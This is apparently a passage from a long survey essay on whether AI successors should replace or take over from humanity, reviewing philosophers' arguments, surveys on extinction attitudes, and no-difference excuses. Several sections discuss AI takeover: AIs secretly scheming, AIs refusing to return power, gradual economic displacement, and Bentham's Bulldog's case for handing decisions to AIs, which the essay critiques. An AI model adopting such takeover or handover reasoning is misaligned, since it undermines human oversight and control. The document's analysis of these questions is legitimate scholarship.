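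People accept hearing aids and pacemakers because these devices replace something that has stopped working, and their users don't have to keep up with rival machines. Acceptance of these devices is therefore only weak evidence that people are more willing to put machines in their bodies than Alexander allows.

If merging fails and we are left with separate beings, Alexander would want them to be conscious and to be distinct individuals, more like a nation than a hive mind. He would also like them to have art, philosophy and curiosity. He notes that any capable AI would need some science, because even one whose only goal was making paperclips would study physics to make more of them. But music may exist only because of accidents in how human brains developed, and an AI trained ruthlessly for one purpose might have nothing like it.

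His last condition is about how the successors take over. Alexander imagines that scientists detect a fleet of aliens coming to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes of their own and are more advanced than we are, but he still thinks we should defeat them if we can. He doesn't think this is prejudice, any more than it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that people have rights to life, liberty and property, and that beings who would violate those rights aren't as superior as they think.

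On Alexander's view, then, even a wonderful successor can arrive in an unacceptable way. A laboratory could meet his other conditions and fail this one by imposing its creation on people who had refused it. Economic displacement is harder to judge. If AIs outbid humans for land and food under existing laws, they would not have invaded anyone, but people could still lose everything that Alexander wants their rights to protect.

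Alexander doesn't expect AIs that meet his conditions to "appear by default". He expects something between a civilization of likeable robots and a universe of paperclips. He thinks creating successors we could be proud of takes the same work as being able to trust them with decisions about humanity's fate. If he is right, people who want to keep control and people who want a good handover should be doing much the same research for now.

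### Six conditions for a handover

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, gives a more detailed list of what people should check before they hand anything over. He is a philosophy blogger who writes under that name, and he wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought. He argues that people should let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. He also argues that, if AIs are going to make those decisions, they should think carefully about moral questions and change their values when they find good arguments. He notes that readers can accept either claim without the other. Someone who only wants to choose the successor needs only the second.

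Humans would survive this handover. Bentham's Bulldog suggests they might keep control of the solar system while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe, which most people have no plans for. Like Shiller, he thinks designers could make AIs much more virtuous than evolution made us. He also expects AIs to be more intelligent than us, and fast enough to deal with dangers that develop too quickly for a human to follow.

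He sets six conditions:

1. There is strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming. For example, they behave well even when they have a real opportunity to misbehave, or researchers can read their motives from inside the system.
2. They are good at philosophy, want to find out what is right, and sometimes reach moral views that people don't hold.
3. They don't want to fix their present values in place forever.
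4. Their preferences are stable enough to change only for good reasons.
5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions people give them, and vastly more intelligent than us before they take over most decisions.
6. They have done well with lower stakes, such as running a company, and have then spent a period making important decisions jointly with humans.

The condition about philosophy is probably the hardest to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans. But philosophers disagree about most of the questions that matter here. If an AI reached a moral view that no human had ever held, they would have to work out whether it had discovered something or made a clever mistake. A very persuasive AI might do well in the survey even if it were wrong.

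He worries that a company or government could build AIs that favor its own interests and then hand power to them. One of his remedies is to require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan before anyone acts on it. This would help more against a plot by one company than against shared mistakes, because the companies train their models on much of the same writing with similar methods, so the models could all be wrong for the same reason.

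He thinks giving AIs economic and political rights is a more promising route. AIs would be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions, and he sees this as a normal extension of liberal principles to new people. But a company that could copy an AI voter a million times could win an election. A country that wanted to give AIs the vote would first have to control who could copy them, a problem liberal democracies have never had to solve.

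Bentham's Bulldog also answers the worry that a handover can't be undone. He says that keeping power in human hands could become irreversible too, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He doesn't see why it is less risky for humans to hold power and perhaps pass it to AIs than for AIs to hold power and perhaps pass it back. One reason to think it is less risky is that AIs far more capable than us could refuse to give power back, while we might be unable to stop them from taking it. He wants an early handover to include a legal process for humans to retake control, but this would work only while the AIs chose to respect it or were still too weak to ignore it.

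### Does it only have to beat the default?

He allows one exception, saying people shouldn't hand over power until they are sure they have solved alignment, "or unless the alternative is worse". He adds that a handover "must only beat the alternative", because the future will be far from ideal by default. How much his conditions require therefore depends on how bad the alternative is.

Bentham's Bulldog ranks three kinds of future. In an optimal world, people or AIs use resources according to the right moral values. (Readers who don't believe in objective values can substitute their own.) In a compromise world, they follow a fair bargain among reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, as today, nobody directs resources toward any particular moral goal. He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than 10% of the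 value of a compromise world, or less than 1% of the value of an optimal one.

He expects a successful handover to produce an optimal world if objective moral truths exist and a compromise world if they don't. Without a handover, he expects an unguided world.

He thinks the gaps are so large because advanced technology would make a huge amount of value possible, and people can easily miss most of it. In population ethics, for example, totalists look only at total well-being, while supporters of critical-level theories think an extra life improves the world only if its well-being is above some threshold. Suppose the most efficient way to produce well-being is to create enormous numbers of lives barely worth living. Totalists would consider that world the best one available, while supporters of a critical level could consider it worse than an empty one. A civilization that chose the wrong theory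 could miss nearly all the possible value without noticing.

This shows that the gap *could* be large, but not that each step is worth a factor of ten. The numbers also depend on the assumption that twice as many happy minds are about twice as good. Someone who thinks a free and prosperous Earth already contains most of what is worth having might give the unguided world 80 out of 100. On that view, a handover could add little and lose a great deal.

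If the numbers were right and people had only one opportunity to hand over, they should take it even at terrible odds. Even if a failed handover is worth nothing, a 2% chance of an optimal world is worth 2 points, more than twice as much as the unguided world. To justify waiting in that case, Bentham's Bulldog would have to count some failed handovers as much worse than nothing. A failed handover could be that bad if an AI with the wrong values created minds that suffered. He does say it would be extremely bad to give a misaligned AI control of the world, but his ranking leaves that outcome out.

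He argues for part of his picture of the default and assumes the rest. He argues that every past society made terrible moral mistakes, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. He points out that almost all creatures with feelings are wild animals, and that most people have never thought about whether their suffering matters. He expects people to neglect digital minds in the same way, perhaps in far greater numbers. He thinks better information won't be enough, because people who decide that eating meat is wrong mostly go on eating it.

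These are good reasons to expect a human future to contain serious wrongs, but they don't establish how much of its value that future would lose. He also leaves several important steps for later essays, including the odds of getting a near-optimal world and the reasons for expecting AIs to make progress in philosophy. The comparison favors his proposal because he sets a handover that people carry out correctly against a human future that goes about as well as one might expect. A fair test would compare typical cases of each, or the best case of each.

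The essay also contains two different defaults. When Bentham's Bulldog explains why the unguided world would be so poor, he describes humans who stay in charge and ignore good moral advice. But later he argues that humans probably won't stay in charge at all, because AIs will be so much more intelligent that competition favors handing decisions to them. He lists four ways the distant future could go:

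- Humans keep control forever.
- AIs take control but preserve roughly our present values.
- AIs take control without anyone having shaped what they value.
- Reflective AIs take control.

He thinks the first is infeasible over long periods without a lot of top-down coordination. He finds the second frightening, since we would not want any past society to have fixed its values permanently. That leaves the last two, and he concludes that the question is probably what kind of handover we get.

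If he is right about this, the moral failings of human voters are irrelevant, because the alternative to reflective AIs would be AIs that nobody had shaped, whose values would drift toward whatever spreads best. His case against that default is stronger, and it is enough to show that companies should try to build AIs that care about morality. He praises Anthropic for telling its AI, Claude, to follow the true universal ethics if there is one and a consensus among humanity's moral traditions if there isn't. But the case against unguided AIs is no reason to hand over earlier than we must. To justify an earlier handover, he would have to show that human control is feasible for a while but bad, and if it is feasible, a handover isn't inevitable during that time.

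People might also keep control and take advice from AIs. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top chess player, which would only make Carlsen lose more often. The comparison assumes that both want to win the same game and that everyone can tell who is better. Chess players can learn this from thousands of games, but a civilization that handed power to AIs with the wrong values might not get another chance.

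### Successors kept in reserve

The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça avoid much of this by proposing that we prepare artificial successors to take over only if humans die out, for example from runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic. They regard human extinction as a tragedy and don't want anyone to cause it to make way for successors.

The proposal avoids one drawback of building successors on purpose. If the successors take over only after everyone has died, nobody has given up a human future for them, and they only have to be better than an empty planet.

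Alexandre Erler, who replied to them in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that they accept extinction too quickly. The money and talent needed to prepare successors could instead go toward preventing the catastrophe, for example by making AI safer. He grants that nobody can be sure of preventing every catastrophe and that it may be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case. Society can fund both, so the question is how much to spend on each. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but preventable will put most of the money into prevention.

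Erler also points out that this insurance doesn't cover one of the main risks. If the catastrophe were a superintelligent AI that had escaped human control, it might well have a use for the computers the successors needed, and so it might stop them from ever starting. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors could already be in place and fight back. In that case, engineers would have built friendly AI powerful enough to restrain a hostile superintelligence, and Erler says we should expect that AI to be able to save humans too.

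Such a system could also act too early. Machines that could run a civilization after humans had died could probably also run one while humans were still alive, so they would have to recognize extinction correctly and do nothing until then. If they mistook a war or a long communications failure for the end of humanity, they might cause the extinction they were built to insure against.

Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that successors might have no experiences at all and still be continuous with us. Erler finds this strange but coherent. On one popular theory, you survive as long as a strong enough chain of memories, beliefs and desires links you to someone in the future. If beliefs and memories are just ways of processing information, an unconscious machine could have yours, and you could survive human extinction as that machine. The machine might even have a good life if some good things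 in life, such as knowledge or achievement, don't depend on how anything feels.

Erler doesn't find these assumptions fully persuasive, and his comparison with life as a sleepwalker counts against such a future even if the assumptions are true. The insurance would be much more valuable if the successors were conscious. Researchers would then have to learn how to create consciousness and test for it, and they might make creatures suffer in the process.

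### Judging lives that don't exist yet

Anyone choosing a successor needs to tell a good one from a bad one. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher Roden (2013) explains why this may be impossible in advance, a problem he calls the posthuman impasse.

Technology we are developing now might lead to beings very different from us. Since we would have helped create them, we seem to have a duty to consider whether their lives would be good. But they might think in ways we can't follow, or have experiences so unlike ours that we couldn't tell whether their lives were worth living. Some might not experience themselves as a single person with a life that could go well or badly. So we seem to have a duty that we can't carry out. Roden thinks it would still be irresponsible to ignore these beings and consider only the effects on humans when so much is at stake.

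Roden doesn't think there is a human essence, so he rejects judging a successor by whether it lacks something essential to being human, such as moral reasoning. He defines posthumans by what they can do without us. In his account, humans belong to a vast network that includes languages, laws, cities and machines. Even a toothbrush is part of it, because it depends on the network and contributes to it. A posthuman is a descendant of some part of this network, biological or artificial, that technology has changed so much that it can survive and reproduce outside the network, a change Roden calls disconnection.

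This definition doesn't settle what posthumans would be like. Roden thinks we could learn this only by letting the process run, just as nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted the computer industry from the work of a few logicians. But he sees no reason to think posthumans would be permanently incomprehensible. Once some existed, people might learn to understand them, perhaps with help from beings that could think like both humans and posthumans.

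He concludes that if we have a duty to evaluate posthumans, and can do so only once they exist, then we have an interest in creating them or becoming posthuman ourselves.

Many people will object that we should be cautious about something that could kill us all, but Roden thinks a sensible form of caution is compatible with nearly reaching disconnection. He argues that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including giving up a technology. A sensible rule would require some evidence of harm before people stopped, and evidence about disconnection will appear only when people have nearly reached it.

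His argument about evidence is reasonable up to a point, because people do learn about a technology by building early versions of it. But avoiding the harm a test could cause can matter more than learning the result, as when the test is eating a mushroom to find out whether it is poisonous.

Roden's definition also makes it hard to learn from safe experiments. As long as an AI needs humans to supply its power and repair its machines, people can study it and switch it off, but it isn't yet posthuman. Once it can manage without us, we can see what an independent AI is like, but we may no longer be able to do anything about it. The tests that Bentham's Bulldog wants have the same problem, because seeing an AI run a company well under human supervision doesn't show how it would behave without supervision.

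Bentham's Bulldog and Faggella also want successors that keep changing. Faggella requires a successor to develop new powers by itself, and Bentham's Bulldog refuses to hand over to AIs that would lock in their values. So even a designer who knew exactly what she had built would have chosen only how the process started. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the right outcome would probably look bizarre to us. If so, our reaction would be a poor guide to whether the process had gone well, and we couldn't count on meeting the requirement in Faggella's definition that we gladly prefer the result.

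Default successors would be just as hard to judge in advance, though, and people would share responsibility for them too, because companies that sell AI for profit would help create them. A designer who can't prove that her successor would live well may still know enough to avoid some bad designs. For example, if an early version showed clear signs of distress while it still depended on humans, she could stop building it. A company that had never asked whether its AI could suffer might go on making copies.

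## Humans have a claim to continue

Derek Shiller and Daniel Faggella both ask whether a successor would be better than us. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery doesn't think humans should make way even for a better one. She wouldn't sterilize or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same way about humanity.

She most often hears the objection that it's arbitrary to define value as requiring biological humans. She agrees that such a definition would be hard to justify, but she isn't offering one. She prefers her own kind, as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she thinks successionists go wrong by denying that preference altogether.

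People don't usually expect anyone to give an impartial reason for favoring their own family. A father who pays for his daughter's education doesn't have to show that she deserves it more than the girl next door. Panickssery told a reader that it would be weird to expect him to prefer her family to his own. But she does expect other people to agree that everyone may prefer their own family, and to want the human species to continue.

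Panickssery cares about the people she belongs with, and she could go on caring about them while admitting that the successors would be happier. Her preference for humans looks like a bias if Shiller is right that it makes no moral difference what a child is made of, but she isn't claiming that silicon makes a mind worth less.

A reader objected that biology also gave him an urge to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. Someone replied that we suppress urges like that because they conflict with other things we want, and that love of our own kind usually doesn't. The reader answered that for him it might conflict, because he also wants as much joy and as many kinds of mind as possible.

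Nearly everyone still thinks, on reflection, that it is acceptable to favor their own family within limits. A mother may feed her own child first, but she may not rob other children to do so. By analogy, humans may decline to make way for AIs that nobody has built yet, but may not mistreat conscious AIs that already exist.

### The chimps and the llamas

Panickssery would accept an extremely gradual improvement of humans, as long as each generation endorsed it. The process would resemble apes evolving into humans, where each generation came from the one before and no outsider displaced anyone. She contrasts that evolution with a scenario in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet.

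The llamas are good and don't kill anyone, so the example leaves out most of what people fear about an AI takeover. If the chimps still seem to have lost something, a successor's merits don't make up for the loss. But part of our reaction may come from the forced sterilization. If the chimps had freely chosen to have no more children, as Shiller proposes for humans, it would be harder to say anyone had wronged them.

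Some people told Panickssery that if she accepts slow evolution, she should also accept a fast simulation of it. A computer could simulate her family and their descendants at enormous speed, and the last generation could come out and repopulate the world. She agrees that this might be fine if the simulation had no errors and the people in it lived lives as real as ours. But the computer would have to simulate every generation fully, because she values her children for themselves and not for the grandchildren they might produce. She is less sure about letting someone edit her genes one at a time until she became her own distant descendant, but she thinks she might if she could reflect on each step and endorse it.

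The condition that each generation endorses the change is hard to apply. One reader wrote that his 2010 self would have been horrified by the person he became. He fought some of the changes for months, but by 2025 he approved of them all. Approval afterwards is too easy a test, for the reason Joe Carlsmith gave about the ancient Greeks. If the earlier generation has to approve in advance, much of human history fails the test, because parents have often hated what their children came to believe. Panickssery might do better with a weaker condition, that each generation raises the next and has a chance to argue with it.

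She makes an exception for cases where extinction is nearly inevitable, and this exception matters a great deal for the default-trajectory argument. In those cases, she thinks it's worth trying to build a worthy successor. She says she would understand someone who thought the end of humanity was completely inevitable and was glad that AIs at least would carry on. But she rejects the idea that a better successor would justify choosing extinction.

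She also thinks the risk of AI destroying humanity is low, so the exception doesn't apply for her. She therefore disagrees mostly with the default-trajectory argument's forecast. Someone who shared her love of humanity but agreed with Richard Sutton about the future could join Faggella in designing successors, though with much more regret.

### A right that others could claim

Rudolf Laine defends a similar preference by describing a walk in a forest. A stranger offers the walker a "forestier" forest, with plastic plants and with drones instead of birds. The walker says he likes real plants because they grow, smell nice and rustle in the wind. The stranger promises plastic that does each of these things better. Laine thinks nobody can list everything they value about a forest, let alone about love or happiness, so a machine that maximized the features on the list could destroy the rest.

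He makes the same complaint about people who say that complexity is what really matters. On one standard mathematical definition, a universe of random noise, which nobody wants, would be as complex as possible.

One reader replied that Laine had made his argument easier by choosing plastic. Forests can get better, and American ones have become much worse. Loggers have cut 96% of the old-growth redwood forests on the West Coast, and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. The reader would happily trade some of today's forests for one with enormous climbable trees, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes, but he wouldn't replace them all, because variety also has value. This partly concedes Laine's point, since someone who keeps some old forests when better ones are available values something besides how good each forest is.

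Laine's remedy for successionism is "a certain territoriality". He thinks people are allowed to have goals without justifying them in objective terms, and that they and their descendants should be allowed to go on living and holding power even if somebody proved that another arrangement would be better.

The same reader pointed out that anyone could say this. The staff of an AI company could ignore Laine and protect their own work. AIs could claim the entire reachable universe, whatever humans thought. Even if Laine added a rule against aggression, AIs could displace humans gradually without violating anyone's property rights. If everybody pursues their own goals without having to justify them, developers will build powerful AI and it will take over, which is the succession Laine wanted to prevent.

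This is a strong objection to a right to take whatever you want, but Laine is mainly defending a right to keep what you have. Everyone can hold that kind of right at once, just as my right to stay in my house doesn't threaten your right to stay in yours. A company that built a successor to humanity would be risking what other people have, and the right to run a business doesn't cover that. The reader's objection is stronger when applied to gradual displacement, which doesn't involve an attack.

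A reader of Panickssery's essay suggested a trade in which people who want ordinary human lives would keep everything within a billion light years, and people with grander plans would take the rest. Others doubted that this would satisfy everyone. Someone who can't bear the suffering of wild animals won't feel better because a distant galaxy is full of happy minds. And people who love their ordinary lives may not want to risk them for a small chance of somebody else's utopia. But the suggestion shows that humans' claim to continue can be modest, because it need only cover part of the future.

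### Which side are you on?

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our species in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006. He argued that the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. We therefore can't appeal to the cosmos to justify favoring humans, or to show that we should give way to something grander. Williams thought the fact that humans matter to one another was enough to justify this loyalty.

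He also explained why he didn't think this was like racism. Racists usually feel they have to justify their preference with further claims, for example that the people they despise are lazy or stupid, and these claims are false. But someone who rescues a stranger because "it's a human being" has given her actual reason, and most people accept it.

Williams then imagined aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They study our history and conclude that this part of the universe won't improve until humans are gone. Scott Alexander's aliens come to steal our planet, so we can oppose them as we would any thief, but Williams's aliens may be right about what would be best overall. Williams thought the only question for a human considering joining them would be whose side that person was on.

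Nationalists ask that question too, and they have used it to excuse terrible things. Williams's reply to the charge of racism only partly helps, because someone can be honest about his loyalty and still do wrong in its name. The alien example suits his argument because the humans in it are defending their existence. If the aliens only wanted us to stop eating meat, asking whose side someone was on would sound much worse.

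In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick gives a reason that depends less on taking sides. He argues that humanity is valuable in itself because of its capacities for language, reason, morality, art and science. On his view, this gives us reason to preserve humanity, but not necessarily to produce as much of it as possible, just as someone who loves the Great Barrier Reef wants it to survive but needn't want more reefs like it. Many philosophers think we have no duty to create happy people for their own sake, since people who never exist don't miss anything. This seems to imply that it wouldn't matter if humanity died out painlessly, but Frick's argument offers a reason to prevent that.

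Artificial successors might have every capacity on Frick's list. They would then also be valuable in themselves, but that is no reason to let humanity die out, just as a new reef is no reason to poison the old one. Frick's argument still permits much of what Shiller wants. Shiller allows that some people could live on in a few communities, and that might be enough to preserve humanity in Frick's sense. The argument also supports our continued existence but has little bearing on who should be in charge, so Laine, who wants humans to keep power as well, needs a separate argument for that.

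### A formula for loyalty

In *Eigenism*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, tries to express loyalty mathematically. He says a person or community should judge an outcome by adding up *c* × *w* for every being in it. *w* is how well the being's life goes, and *c* is a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the person's or community's "pattern" the being carries. The pattern consists of things like memories, relationships, values and projects.

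Egoists set *c* at 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, while utilitarians set it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks thinks the right view is somewhere between the two. He doesn't consider a mother biased for saving her own child from a fire instead of two strangers, because the child shares her life and carries far more of her pattern than the strangers do.

To measure *c*, he borrows a method from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley for dividing credit among people who contribute to a shared result. A being gets all the credit for a piece of a pattern that only it carries, but only a millionth of the credit if a million beings carry the same piece.

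Hendrycks uses this to resist a problem Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living could have more total happiness than a billion people with joyful lives, so a utilitarian apparently ought to prefer the AIs.

Suppose that each human life scores 100 and each AI life scores 1. The AIs then have a thousand times as much well-being as the humans. Suppose also that the AIs carry half of humanity's pattern, such as its languages and general knowledge, and that only humans carry the other half. Hendrycks's formula gives these results:

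- With humans alone, the total is 100.
- If the AIs live beside the humans, they get almost all the credit for the shared half of the pattern, and the total falls to about 50.5.
- If the AIs replace the humans, the other half of the pattern disappears, and the total is 0.5.

Hendrycks concludes that his theory prevents replacement. But this depends on the AIs being only barely happy. If each AI life scored 1,000, replacement would come to 500 and beat the human world easily. The theory therefore doesn't rule out the very happy successors that Shiller has in mind. It does count against getting rid of humans to make room for them, because having both would come to about 550. (If the two groups competed for the same resources, the human lives might get worse and the advantage could shrink.)

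The formula also gives the same answer however a succession comes about. If succession were certain, a designer who gave the machines more of our history and projects would do better under the formula than companies that never tried to.

An AI could use the formula too, with its own pattern in place of ours, and might then give humans very little weight. Laine's critics raised much the same problem. Hendrycks suggests that AIs should build long private histories with particular people, so that those people carry part of the AI's pattern. He also points out that every AI eventually becomes obsolete. An AI that discards humans for being weak helps establish a rule that its own successors could apply to it. But an AI that expected to stay in power forever would have less reason to worry about that rule.

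### When the last human dies

Torres sorts views about human extinction into three groups. On *equivalence views*, only the process of going extinct is bad. On *further-loss views*, being extinct is bad too. *Pro-extinctionists* think being extinct is better than continuing to exist.

Each group would compare deliberate and default succession differently.

People with an equivalence view would compare how humans die out in each case. They would consider deliberate succession far better if a laboratory persuaded everyone to have artificial children while the default was war and starvation, and far worse if the laboratory used force while the default was a gentle decline in births. The two would be equally bad if they killed the same number of people in the same way.

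Torres adds that knowing you are among the last people alive could cause a special kind of despair. In other disasters, people can comfort each other by saying it isn't the end of the world. A publicly known plan to replace humanity over three centuries would expose about ten generations to that knowledge. Under default succession, people might not realize what was happening until late. The plan could therefore cause more grief even if nobody died early, unless the last humans thought of the machines as their children.

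Further-loss views give different rankings because their supporters disagree about what extinction destroys. Torres quotes Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who wrote in 2013 that the worst thing about extinction would be that there are no future generations. If happy machines count as future generations, replacing us with them would avoid that loss, and a designer who made them happier than accidental successors would improve on the default.

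The twentieth-century philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had already died, because nobody would remember them. Successors designed to remember the dead could prevent this. Machines that took over by accident might delete our archives to save space.

Samuel Scheffler thinks that valuing something involves wanting it to last, and he lists singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes among the human activities that would end with us. If we value these as human activities, any complete replacement of humanity would end them, planned or not.

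Someone who agrees with Scheffler, Williams or Panickssery therefore has a strong reason not to give up even a small chance of a human future. But if there were no such chance, Scheffler's argument would not make deliberate succession worse than default succession.

Pro-extinctionists don't necessarily want successors. David Benatar, the best known of them, thinks existence brings so much pain that it would have been better never to have been born. He accepts only a peaceful extinction in which people stop having children. Machines that could suffer would continue the suffering he wants to end. People who want humans to disappear for the sake of nature might not welcome machines that needed mines and power stations. Both would probably prefer no successor. If there had to be one, they would probably prefer one that couldn't suffer or damage nature.

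So none of the three groups ranks outcomes by whether anyone intended them. Torres chooses to focus on whether extinction is good or bad, and says less about whether causing it is right or wrong. Someone who thinks deliberate succession is worse even when the outcome is the same needs a reason based on the act itself.

### Losing humanity to other humans

In October 2026, Torres complained that the word "successionism" hides the people who reject AI successors but want to transform humanity. Torres expects these people to argue publicly with supporters of AI successors about which kind of extinction is better.

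Torres's examples vary in strength. Sam Altman signed up with Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve people's brains so that someone could digitize them later, but a person can want to survive death without wanting the species to end. Dario Amodei has written that copies of human minds in software might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", and noted that this carries risks. Torres treats transcendence as Amodei's ultimate goal, which goes further than what Amodei wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is famous for warning that AI will kill everyone, comes closer to what Torres describes. Torres quotes him asking whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

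Panickssery's view is vulnerable to this complaint because she would accept gradual transformation. If every generation endorsed a small change, she would have no objection, even if the process ended with no humans left. But she wants people who refuse to change to keep their place. A reader pointed out that most humans might eventually decide that having an unenhanced child is child abuse. Panickssery answered that this worries her a lot, and that many futures other people call positive would be undemocratic and against her interests.

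If the claim to continue belonged only to humanity as a whole, a majority could give it up on everyone's behalf, and an AI that faithfully carried out the majority's wishes could end the human species as we know it. To rule this out, the claim would have to belong to individuals and families as well.

### What people say about extinction

Panickssery believes that most people share her preference for humans. Psychologists have asked people about human extinction, though not about successors.

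Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people think something extra is lost when the last humans die. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was bigger between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who choose the second difference think extinction is uniquely bad, as further-loss views imply.

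The researchers put this question to 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Different participants saw different versions of the question. The table gives the share who thought extinction was uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
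|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder to think about the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Survival leads to a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most people's first reaction is close to Torres's equivalence view. They think about the victims, and 80% of humanity is already an almost unimaginable number of victims. When the question made the victims less prominent or mentioned the future, more people saw a further loss. (The sterility version had no statistically significant effect in the American sample.)

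People cared more about survival when the future was happier, but this utopia result may not support Shiller, because the question also told them that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. They could have been mourning the happiness, the culture or the humans, and artificial successors might preserve the first two. A separate survey asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the middle, which is a small reason to doubt that people answering the utopia question cared only about happiness.

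*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said that human extinction within a century would be bad. Between 6% and 10% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. On average, participants considered even a painless extinction bad, though less bad than a painful one. The reasons they agreed with most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Successors might continue our progress, but Shiller and Panickssery disagree about whether they would count as the future generations.

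People can care about extinction without putting it first. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind issues such as health care and homelessness. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

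To find out whether people want humans in particular to continue, researchers would have to describe two equally peaceful extinctions, one that leaves happy, conscious machines behind and one that leaves nothing. They could then ask people to compare the first with a future in which humans survive but are less happy than the machines would have been. Panickssery is probably right about how most people would answer. The result would matter more to her argument than to Shiller's, because she thinks that what people want is itself a reason, while he thinks they could be mistaken about what should replace them.

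## Does it excuse an act that the outcome would have come anyway?

Suppose humans have a claim to continue, as Nina Panickssery thinks, but will be replaced whatever any one laboratory does. The people who run a laboratory that builds successors could then say they took nothing from humanity that it would otherwise have kept. They would be making a no-difference argument, that an act is excused because its outcome would have happened anyway.

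People make the same excuse for not voting, or for selling weapons to a dictator who could buy them elsewhere. The excuse is especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) explains that they can condemn an act only if it makes a difference. When many people together cause something terrible but none of them makes a difference alone, consequentialists seem unable to condemn anyone, even though the result is the kind of thing they care about.

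### The weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or a torturer, so if the excuse works for the scientist, it seems to work for almost anyone.

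Glover separates this excuse from the claim that one's act makes only a *small* difference, which he thinks is usually a bad argument. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty but want to do it again, so each takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit decides he has harmed no one, though the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of it.

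Economic displacement by AI could happen in the same way. A manager who replaces one department with AI does almost nothing to end human control of the economy. But if a million managers together took control away from 8 billion people, each manager's share would equal disempowering 8,000 people. So a succession that nobody chose could still involve a lot of wrongdoing, though most of the managers wouldn't know what they were contributing to.

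The scientist's claim that his contribution is zero is harder to answer. Glover looks for effects the scientist has left out. If he turned the job down, he could look for more useful research, while whoever took the job instead might not have done anything useful otherwise. His colleagues might also think less of weapons research if he refused on principle, whereas an applicant who fails to get the job has no such influence. And if the scientist takes the job planning to work as slowly as he can without getting fired, he will have to deceive people every day, which may change him.

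Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When people stop buying a currency, for example, others lose confidence in it and stop buying too. In a spiral, one person's decision can matter more than it seems to.

Glover admits that such side effects are sometimes too weak to tip the balance, for example if the scientist has no influence, a large family and little hope of finding other work. In those cases, he thinks we should accept the excuse. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that a brave person can refuse to take part in lies even if lies rule the world. People who follow it avoid taking part in wrongdoing, but others may suffer as a result. Glover thinks we admire such people and then wrongly assume that their decisions must be right.

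A junior engineer at an AI company may be in much the same position as Glover's obscure scientist, but the head of a leading laboratory isn't. If she announces that her laboratory will build humanity's successor, investors, rivals and governments will react, so she can't claim that her decision changes nothing. To decide whether she has an excuse, we have to estimate those reactions.

### George and the keener chemist

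Bernard Williams, who defended loyalty to our species, thought philosophers often invent far-fetched side effects to reach a respectable conclusion. In *Utilitarianism*, his 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart, he described a case in which side effects do little to support such a conclusion.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and their small children are suffering as a result. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older man says that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will probably push the research faster. He admits that this is partly why he wants George to have it.

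For a utilitarian, George should obviously accept, because his family will be better off and work on the weapons will go more slowly. Williams disagrees. He says that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, in a way that we aren't for what other people do. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, and Williams finds it absurd to expect him to set that aside because other people's plans have changed the utilitarian calculation.

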